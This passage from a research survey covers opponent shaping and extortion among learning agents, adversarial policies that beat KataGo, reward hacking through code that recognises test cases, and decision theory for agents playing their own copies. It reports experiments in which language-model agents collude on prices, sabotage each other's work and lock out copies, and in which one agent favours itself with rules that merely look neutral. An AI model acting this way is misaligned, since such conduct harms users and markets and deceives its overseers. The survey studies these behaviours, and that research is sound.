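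*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes this behaviour as arrogant. One remedy is for each agent to model the other as a LOLA learner, then as a learner that models a LOLA learner, and so on. If this sequence converges, the agents end up with correct models of each other. In one test game, a measure of the remaining inconsistency fell from 0.08 to 0.000002 by the sixth level when the assumed step size was 0.1, but rose from 128 to 131,072 when it was 1. The paper's own method avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player's update rule, until each rule is correct given the other.

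Willi and colleagues proved that learners with correct models of their partners can still move away from good resting points. LOLA's wrong model of the partner had seemed the likely cause of this behavior. In the example above, two learners with correct models would still come to rest at a total of about 1.17. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues' method found policies with a nearly optimal total payoff, but it did not find tit-for-tat.

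### Learning over a whole training history

LOLA usually looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extends the horizon with M-FOS, a method that plays a larger game in which each step is a full episode of the original game. At each step, M-FOS observes both players' current policies and chooses the policy it will play next. Its reward is its return in that episode. The partner learns between episodes, and in the matrix games one run of the larger game includes 100 of these updates. M-FOS can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good way to steer the partner, without knowing the partner's learning rule or differentiating through it.

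Against naive learners, M-FOS learned extortion. In the example with x and y, player 1 earns 2 − x once the partner always cooperates, so it prefers the lowest x at which the partner still learns to cooperate. At x = 5/7, the partner then earns 3/7 and player 1 earns 9/7, three times as much. The partner still earns more than the 0 it would get by defecting. Setting x closer to one half would make the payoffs even more one-sided, but the partner would learn to cooperate more slowly. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that some simple strategies can hold a player's gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the partner's, whatever the partner does.

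M-FOS also exploited LOLA learners. But two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when Lu and colleagues trained each with naive partners at first and gradually replaced those partners with the other M-FOS agent.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B episodes in parallel before it updates. An action by the shaper affects only its own copy of the current episode, but through the update it affects all B copies of every later episode. The correct credit for an action in copy b is therefore

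(1/B) × (rest of this episode's return in copy b) + (1/B) × Σ (later returns in all B copies).

M-FOS leaves out the 1/B in front of the current return. Suppose B is 16, and a cooperative move lowers the current return by 1 but raises later returns by 0.1 in every copy. The correct credit is −1/16 + 0.1 = 0.0375, so the move is worth making. M-FOS instead computes −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so the agent learns to avoid the move. Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, uses the correct weights. It needs only the agent's own observations and doesn't require second derivatives.

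They tested COALA-PG on 20 consecutive episodes of ten rounds each, using a recurrent neural network that remembered all 200 rounds. Naive partners remembered only the current episode. Agents trained only with naive partners first got them to defect rarely, then exploited them towards the end. In a second experiment, each agent met a naive learner 75% of the time and another COALA-PG agent otherwise, without being told which. These agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Agents trained without naive learners defected, as did agents trained in the mixed pool with the M-FOS weighting. M-FOS agents had cooperated in Lu and colleagues' experiments on the same game, but those experiments used much simpler policies and exactly calculated returns.

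### Why two extorters may come to cooperate

It seems odd that cooperation should depend on having easy victims in the pool. The example helps to explain it if both players now use the reciprocal policy, with probabilities x₁ and x₂, and both cooperate in the first round. Adding up all rounds without discounting, player 1 earns

(1 + 2x₂ − x₁)/(1 − x₁x₂).

Two extorters with x = 5/7 earn 3.5 each before cooperation breaks down. If player 1 switches to x₁ = 1, it earns 5 and its partner earns 8. The partner then gains by switching too, because cooperation never ends once both have switched. A player gains by raising its own x if its partner's is above one half, and by lowering it if its partner's is below. Two agents that start near zero and meet only each other therefore stay near zero. Practice against naive learners moves both above one half, because extortion works there, and each then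 has a reason to cooperate with the other.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with exact gradients. Agents that had learned to extort naive learners came to cooperate when paired with each other. In a mixed pool, agents that started by always defecting learned to cooperate. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to a slightly different policy because it shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

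This also helps to explain LOLA's results. When a LOLA agent looks only a few updates ahead, the partner it models is still close to the real one, which is itself a shaper, so the agent has incentives both to shape and to cooperate. When it looks 20 updates ahead, the modeled partner has become a naive learner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Two such agents earned little from each other, but when Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of the agents' policies, the learner cooperated on unfair terms.

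COALA-PG also worked in a small grid game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and players can freeze each other for five steps. Agents trained with it got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, and shared it more fairly among themselves. The naive partners were still better off than with agents trained by the other methods, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less often.

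### Adapting within a single game

In all of these experiments, some agents learn quickly and others learn slowly enough to watch them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) dropped this division. Its agents are recurrent networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Training changes an agent's weights only between games, but its behaviour can adapt during a game as the history grows. Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a partner that follows five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

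Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict actions and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds, and favours actions that lead to higher simulated returns. Learning agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. The researchers then tested the proposed explanation one stage at a time.

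The first agent trained only against random partners. It learned to work out a partner's policy during the game and to move towards a best response. This is learning in the same sense as a naive learner's updates, but it happens within 100 rounds and without changing the weights.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which was open to manipulation because it adapted to whatever its partner rewarded. The extorter earned about 1.25 per round with A2C and about 0.9 with the predictive method. Mutual cooperation would have given it 1, so only the A2C extorter did better by extorting. The predictive extorter earned more than its partner, but the two together earned less than they would have by cooperating.

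Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. The agents learned to cooperate with the predictive method. With A2C, they moved towards cooperation at first but returned to defection in some runs.

Partway through training in the mixed pool, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected against random partners that did not reciprocate.

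Two ablations support the explanation. In the first, the agents trained only with each other and ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, this ablation also replaced the pretraining data, so it changed two things at once. The second ablation is stronger evidence because it kept the random partners but told each agent whom it was facing, and this also led to mutual defection. An agent that knows its partner from the start has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape.

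### Cooperation or extortion

The same trained agent can cooperate with one partner and exploit another. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, DUOS, to serve as an agent's learning rule. After each 20-round match, DUOS uses the agent's own experience and payoffs to adjust the agent's policy, without access to the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

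In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a DUOS agent and a naive learner both cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. At those rates the naive learner earns about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 or more it would have earned by always defecting. This is worse for the naive learner than the extortion described above, which leaves the victim better off than mutual defection. When Lee and colleagues repeated the runs with the DUOS agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The DUOS agent gets its advantage by changing its policy over time, as Deng and colleagues' optimiser does by switching from Top to Bottom.

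Two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. However, 40% of the training was self-play, in which both copies received credit for the average of their payoffs. One copy's gain at the other's expense cancels out in that average, so the result doesn't show that cooperation would emerge between agents that each maximise only their own payoff.

Agents that have only learned to exploit can do badly against each other. In Lee and colleagues' version of chicken, M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, trained only against naive learners and learned to go straight. When each played a copy of itself, they had the two lowest scores of all the methods.

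Language models can shape each other too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned pairs of small, 2-billion-parameter models on repeated games. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When one model updated only after watching its partner learn over five episodes, it learned to exploit the partner in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. In the stag hunt and a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, where that model had less to gain at its partner's expense, it steered both models towards the better outcome. The models answered with a single token, without written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how models that reason about their partners would behave.

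The cooperative results depend heavily on training. The pool had to include partners worth adapting to or shaping, and the agents needed a history long enough to see how a partner responds. Weis and colleagues tested their approach only on the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where one number per round fully describes what a partner did. In the Coin Game, which has many more states, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and showed no sign of shaping its partner.

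## Whether a trained policy acts as a rational player

The shaping methods in the previous section work on partners that shift towards behavior that increases their payoff. A naive learner does this during training. Once training ends, the policy may not pursue the payoff its designers rewarded, and it may respond badly to opponents it has never met. A rational player pursues its payoff and responds well to opponents, but a trained policy can do one without the other.

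### Reward during training and goals afterwards

Under Cross's rule, the reward only determines how much more likely the chosen action becomes. The policy-gradient methods that train many robots and language models similarly adjust the network so that whatever produced a well-rewarded action is more likely to happen again. The reward is usually not an input to the policy, and the finished policy runs without it.

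Some AI safety researchers conclude that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward whenever a scanner registers a parcel on the right shelf. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to shelve parcels, which could be an aim to get parcels onto shelves, an aim to turn the scanner's light green, or just a set of habits. All of these earn the same reward in training, so selecting for reward doesn't favour one over another.

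Convergence theorems guarantee that Q-learning finds the policy with the highest reward if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A robot that has never waved a loose label at the scanner does not meet that condition, so the theorems give no reason to expect that it will start.

But training can produce a policy that itself works out how to get reward. Suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two swap roles about once in 200 rounds. A policy without memory that finished training before the first swap keeps pulling the same lever after the swap, and its success rate drops to 20%. A network with memory that trained through many swaps can do much better. After a long run of mostly successful pulls, a fourth failure in a row makes a swap more likely than not, so the best policy then changes levers, without any change to its weights.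 The agents of Weis and colleagues had learned to adapt in a similar way to a partner within a single game.

Designers build some other systems to choose options with high scores. A Go program that searches ahead picks moves that lead to a high estimated chance of winning. A language model can generate twenty answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The argument is also weaker for language models because they are trained on text about rewards and reinforcement learning before their own reward training starts, so that training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning.

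Both outcomes are possible, and ordinary performance cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, a test must separate the reward from the task. For example, the warehouse robot could be given a choice between shelving a parcel while the scanner is off and triggering the scanner with an empty box. If it knows what each option does and reliably picks the empty box across many such tasks, it is pursuing the reward signal.

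A programming model can earn reward in an unintended way by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. This is weak evidence that the model aims for reward, because a model that aims to pass tests would do it just as readily. A model's statement that it wants "a higher reward" is also weak evidence, because people use similar phrases when they just mean doing well.

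### Whose payoffs a copy pursues

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only to match the expert's actions, so the policy has no reward to maximise. GAIL gives its policy a reward, but at equilibrium the discriminator scores every action the same, so the policy cannot increase its reward by changing its actions.

If the expert was maximising some payoff, a perfect copy gets the same payoff under the recorded conditions. The recordings also fit many other payoffs, including one that is zero everywhere, so they don't show which one the expert was maximising. This matters when conditions change. Suppose a driver takes a bridge to work because it saves ten minutes, then switches to another route when the city introduces a toll that the driver thinks is too high. A clone that has never seen a toll may keep using the bridge, even though its behaviour before the toll was just as consistent with trying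 to save time and money as the driver's was.

A policy cloned from several experts can be optimal for none of their payoffs. If one driver always takes the fast road and another always takes the scenic one, a policy cloned from their pooled recordings takes each road half the time. This is optimal only under a payoff that values the two roads equally, which neither driver has. Language models learn from text by people with opposing interests, such as buyers and sellers or prosecutors and defendants, so the prompt largely determines which side a model imitates. An analyst who attributes a payoff to such a model has to specify the prompts under which it applies.

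Even a copy of experts in equilibrium may leave other players with profitable deviations (see the section on imitating several experts). So we can't conclude that a copy responds well to anyone just because we know whose payoff it appears to pursue.

### Strong Go programs that lose to strange play

A program can explicitly pursue its payoff and still respond badly to an opponent. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and chooses moves by searching ahead, guided by a neural network that estimates who is winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that did not play Go well but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

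Its main attack, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help. An equilibrium policy would win at least half its games against any opponent, averaged over both colours. KataGo was therefore far from equilibrium, even though it could beat every human player in normal games.

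Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 had started a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo.

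They then trained new adversaries against both defended programs. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| First defence, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
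| First defence, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | 512 |
| First defence, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Second defence, after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Second defence, after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The separately trained adversary in the last row took less than 5%.

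The defences did help. More search made the defended programs harder to beat, and after nine rounds the final KataGo could beat all eight earlier adversaries. But a policy that is a best response to every opponent so far can still lose to the next one. The new cyclic attacks differed from the old ones mainly in the size and shape of the groups, and a human player would find both about equally easy to stop.

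For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a new program with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, other strong convolutional programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, share KataGo's weakness. The transformer program also lost to cyclic attacks. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer points out that the separately trained adversary's attack was also cyclic.

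Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against opponents like itself rarely has to evaluate positions that no strong player would enter. The policies of the copied experts and the pricing programs were similarly unreliable in states that normal play did not reach.

The weakness may well persist. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news article, quotes the eight-time world champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat the best Go programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. Ke said this in a livestream in August 2026, and his remark is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

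### Measuring exploitability and exploiting others

In small games a computer can calculate the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so for games with hidden information and measures exploitability as

e(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where n is the number of players and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. This is the average of the players' possible gains from deviating alone, while the Nash gap is the largest of them. If one player could gain 0.4 and the other nothing, the average is 0.2 and the Nash gap 0.4. Both are zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

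Go is too large for exact calculation, so the result depends on how good the trained adversary is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing competing programs against adversaries trained in the same way. Otherwise, the comparison can mislead. In three of the nine rounds of Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the new adversary did poorly, which made those versions of KataGo look robust. The ninth adversary later beat them too, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

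A policy with low exploitability does not necessarily respond well to a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always shows rock. A best responder would show paper and win every round. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an example from a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In one position, the program chose a tactic that won immediately at least half the time but otherwise lost material. Against a weak player, a slower endgame would probably have won more often. The program is designed to play close to equilibrium and does not try to judge the opponent's strength.

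*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent both to exploit its opponent and to resist being exploited. The agent uses earlier hands to adapt to the opponent's habits. In two small versions of poker, it won significantly more against flawed, hand-written strategies and remained competitive against equilibrium play. Anyone who claims that an agent "best responds" should therefore specify whether it can exploit its current opponent, resist one trained to beat it, or both.

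### Language models as players

Language models learn a lot of game theory from their training text, but they don't always apply it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that anyone might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A player who best responds to the scouts would stop using the liar's reports as soon as they contradicted the others.

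In another experiment, groups of four agents discussed two options and voted. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and the group's combined facts favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. All four agents wanted the same outcome, so conflicting payoffs cannot explain the failures. The groups either did not share the decisive facts or did not give them enough weight.

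Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices.

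Quick agreement doesn't prove that each agent was best responding. If the cheapest seller gets every customer, a seller who slightly undercuts n − 1 rivals multiplies its profit for that round by almost n. Even if the others then punish it forever, keeping to the agreement is rational only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A researcher could test whether the agents understood this by varying the length of the game or the number of sellers and checking whether agreements break down where the calculation predicts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced their rewards. Defecting is rational in a known last round, but it can lower an agent's total reward when many rounds remain.

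It can also be unclear which payoff the agents pursue. In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the other two. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, sometimes after one had locked out the other two. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

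In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest for the fastest version, and the losers abandoned their assigned translations. This would be hard to explain if each agent's payoff were simply the completion of its own translation. The losers acted as if they also valued a fair procedure or what a user would want in such a conflict. However, the winning agent was still competing when it looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but favoured its own language.

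METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a clearer sacrifice in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During an incident at OpenAI, some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for a group of agents, in several cases when they believed their own chances were already poor. A small concern for others is enough to explain this choice. If the sacrifice lowers an agent's own chance of success by 2 percentage points and raises the chances of 100 others by 1 point each, it is worthwhile to an agent that values each of the others' success more than 2% as much as its own. An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse unless it expected something in return.

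We cannot tell from the behaviour alone where such a concern comes from. In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: training to be agreeable, which makes agents give in to pressure; human writing about solidarity; and training that rewards a group for a shared result. These predict different behaviour. An agreeable agent should make fewer sacrifices if nobody asks, while one that values the group's success should still volunteer.

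An agent's behavior also depends on the rules it plays under. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that could sustain cooperation among language models. An agent that cooperates under one mechanism and defects without it may still be playing rationally if the mechanism changes the payoffs.

### Inferring payoffs from low regret

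Analysts usually infer what an agent values by assuming that its behaviour is part of an equilibrium. This assumption is often too strong for agents that are still learning. In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos assumed instead that agents have low regret, and applied the method to bidding data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions.

Suppose an advertiser values each click at v. Let P and C be the average clicks and cost from its actual bids, and P(b) and C(b) what it would have had by always bidding b against the same rival bids. Its average regret is at most ε if, for every fixed bid b,

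v × [P(b) − P] − [C(b) − C] ≤ ε.

The analyst looks for the values of v that satisfy all these inequalities. With two alternative bids, the data might look like this.

| Bids | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $100 |
| Always the higher bid | 120 | $140 |
| Always the lower bid | 70 | $52 |

The higher bid would have bought 20 more clicks for $40, so an advertiser without regret values a click at no more than $2. The lower bid would have saved $48 and lost 30 clicks, so a click must be worth at least $1.60. If the advertiser's regret can be as high as $6 per hour, the range widens to between $1.40 and $2.30. The analyst doesn't need to know what the advertiser believed about its rivals or whether bidding had settled down. An exact equilibrium, repeated every round, would also meet the condition, because no player would have regret on average.

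Sometimes no value per click fits. If the lower bid had brought 95 clicks for $60, a click would have to be worth at least $8 by the comparison with that bid and at most $2 by the other comparison. The value that fits best is $3.20, which still leaves a regret of $24 per hour. The analyst can then conclude that the advertiser was still learning, bid badly, or had a goal that the formula omits, such as staying within a budget.

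Assuming low regret can also mislead, because regret is calculated as if the rivals' behaviour were fixed. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, two firms that both charged 4 sold 30 units each, and a firm that undercut to 3 sold 60. An analyst who did not know the firms' costs and assumed that they had no regret would infer that the cost per unit, c, satisfies 60 × (3 − c) ≤ 30 × (4 − c), so c is at least 2. The true cost was zero. The firms did not undercut because their rival would have retaliated, and the analyst would mistake this restraint for a high cost. The low-regret assumption suits large auctions, where one bidder barely affects the others, better than a market with two firms.

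Even a correct inference describes only part of what makes a player rational. Deng and colleagues' optimiser could exploit a learner that had no regret. The drivers in the section on convergence also had no regret, although they stopped in the road a third of the time.

### Conditions that support a rational-player model

A rational player's choice should not depend on irrelevant wording. An analyst can rename the actions in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, or add 10 to every payoff, without changing any best response. If a language model cooperates in 80 of 100 games under one wording and 30 of 100 under another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and fixed payoffs for the outcomes can't explain it unless the model is indifferent between the two actions. The prisoner's dilemma suits this test because defection is better whatever the partner does. In the stag hunt, words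 like "partner" and "rival" could reasonably change what a player expects the other to do, and therefore change the best response.

Another test is to tell the agent exactly how its opponent plays. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs, always cooperating earns 30 and always defecting earns 14. The best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 32. An agent that cooperates throughout may care about its partner, or may have failed to plan for the last round. Raising the payoff for a lone defection in that round from 5 to 50 helps distinguish these explanations, because an agent that cares only mildly about its partner should then defect. An agent that still cooperates either cares strongly about its partner or is not responding to the payoffs. Asking it to calculate the total for each plan before it plays would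 show whether it can.

The rational-player model is better justified if the agent continues to get feedback, its choices follow changes in the payoffs, and it meets situations like those in training. Evidence against the model includes choices that change with the wording of the problem, large regret under every plausible payoff, and an adversary that can beat the agent after little training. The model may fit an agent under some conditions and not others. KataGo would look close to rational in a tournament against ordinary players, but far from rational in a match against someone who had learned the cyclic attack.

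When the rational-player model fails, the analyst can still predict a frozen policy's behavior by sampling its actions. The other players can then compute their best responses to those actions without assuming anything about the policy's objective.

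## Copies and similar agents whose choices are not independent

Computing a best response to a frozen policy assumes that the policy's actions are independent of the responder's choice. Nash equilibrium makes the same assumption for every player. The assumption is doubtful when both sides run copies of one model, because whatever leads one copy to a choice may lead the other to the same choice.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

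Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against a near-copy of itself. It believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m,

defect: 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m.

Cooperation is better if 3m exceeds 5 − 4m, meaning m is above 5/7, or about 71%. When m is 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. When m is 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

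This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which rates each action by the outcome the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Causal decision theory rates an action only by its effects. A causal theorist replies that the copy chooses separately, so the agent's action cannot change the copy's choice. By the calculation in the opening section, defecting then gives a higher payoff for any fixed probability q that the copy cooperates. Cooperators do get higher payoffs against their copies than defectors do, but on this view that is because their partners cooperate, and each cooperator would have done better still by defecting. An evidential theorist answers that the agent cannot settle on a value of q before choosing, because its own choice is its best evidence about q.

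The evidential argument requires the partner's choice to vary with the agent's own, and a high rate of agreement does not guarantee this. Two unrelated agents that each cooperate 90% of the time make the same choice in 82% of rounds, well above the 5/7 threshold. But each one's partner cooperates 90% of the time regardless, so defecting earns 4.6 on average and cooperating earns 2.7.

The threshold also depends on what the partner does when it doesn't match. If it defects in that case, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting 1, so cooperating is better once m exceeds one third. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) makes a third assumption. When a player considers changing its strategy, a similar partner makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the old one. A shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, under this assumption, no player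 would gain from any change. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 it is the best strategy that all players could share.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect, and one considers cooperating with a small probability y. This lowers its payoff by y, but the partner's matching change, b times as large, raises it by about 4by, so mutual defection is stable only if b is at most 1/4. If both cooperate, a player that defects with a small probability y gains 2y and loses 3by through the partner's change, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3. Between these values, the equilibrium is mixed. At b = 1/2, each player cooperates with probability 2/3.

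Larger groups need more similarity to get the same payoff guarantee. Kundu and colleagues prove that with n equally similar players, each gets within R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) of the payoff from the best shared strategy, where R is the range of payoffs and b measures the players' similarity. If R is 5 and b is 0.95, each player's shortfall is at most 0.25 with two players and about 1.85 with ten.

### What trial and error teaches

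A Q-learner has no built-in decision theory, and what it learns depends on how its partner's choice is connected to its own. Suppose the copy matches the action the learner actually takes with probability m, perhaps because both usually draw the same random numbers. After trying both actions many times, the learner estimates the value of cooperation as 3m and of defection as 5 − 4m. It therefore cooperates if m is above 5/7, as evidential decision theory recommends.

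The result changes if the copy has the same policy but draws its own action. Let p be the policy's probability of cooperating. A round in which the learner cooperates earns 3p on average, and one in which it defects earns 1 + 4p. The policy as a whole earns

p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p².

The average payoff rises from 1 when the policy always defects to 3 when it always cooperates. But whatever the probability p of cooperating, defecting earns on average 1 + p more than cooperating. The Q-learner compares the payoffs of the two actions, so it learns to defect and ends up with 1 instead of 3. In this case, it does what causal decision theory recommends.

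*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this second kind of dependence in general. In its model, rewards and next states depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. Its practical example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are, and careful driving does better in the data. Once drivers know this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often.

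The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the clear one. In many versions, the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can model these versions, and standard learning methods then work as usual. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only the policy's probabilities.

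A value-based learner such as a Q-learner can provably converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action, given that the agent has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that in the limit it takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If the policy converged to one that took a worse action than another available, that action's estimate would eventually be lower and the learner would stop taking it.

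Always defecting against a copy is ratifiable, but always cooperating is not, because a single defection against a copy that always cooperates would earn 5. Bell and colleagues note that in any symmetric game against one's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. Such learners can therefore settle only on the equilibrium for independent players, even though their policies are identical.

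A learner can avoid this result in two ways. First, it may stop exploring and never find out what reward defection gives. In the limit it only has to be indifferent among the actions it still takes, so it can keep cooperating every time. Second, it can assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. If it and its copy both use one policy for a long stretch and then another, it observes the total reward 1 + 3p − p² and learns to cooperate.

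Some learners never converge to a fixed policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, waits in the city where that policy is likely to send it. The only ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random trials, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Learners with Boltzmann exploration often do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, they reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, which is optimal, if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which these learners cannot converge either. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, simulated learners kept cycling, but there is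 no proof that they must.

The reward can also be the expected utility that an overseer calculates for an action. Oesterheld (2019) examines agents that maximise this score. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. If the overseer sees only the action and reasons evidentially with m at 90%, it scores cooperation at 2.7 and defection at 1.4, so the agent learns to cooperate whatever its own decision theory. An overseer that reasons causally would teach the agent to defect.

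### The grain of truth

Unlike a Q-learner, a Bayesian agent models its partner. It starts with a list of strategies its partner might be using, gives each a probability, updates these probabilities after every round, and best-responds to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees all actions, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The main condition, called a grain of truth, is that each agent initially gives the others' true strategies positive probability.

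Even a small grain of truth is enough, because it limits the total prediction error. If the true strategy starts with a probability of 1%, the errors over the whole game, measured by a standard divergence between predicted and true probabilities, add up to at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The game has infinitely many rounds, so the predictions must become accurate for the total to stay within this limit.

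The condition is hard to meet because the partner is learning too. Suppose two players of matching pennies each assume that the other shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability. Each player's best response depends on what it has seen so far, so neither plays with a fixed probability, and each player's list of possible opponent strategies omits the one its opponent is using. Adding the missing strategies doesn't solve this. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a longer list changes the first player's best response, which may then be missing from the second player's list, and extending that list changes the second player's best response in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best responses of agents who use it.

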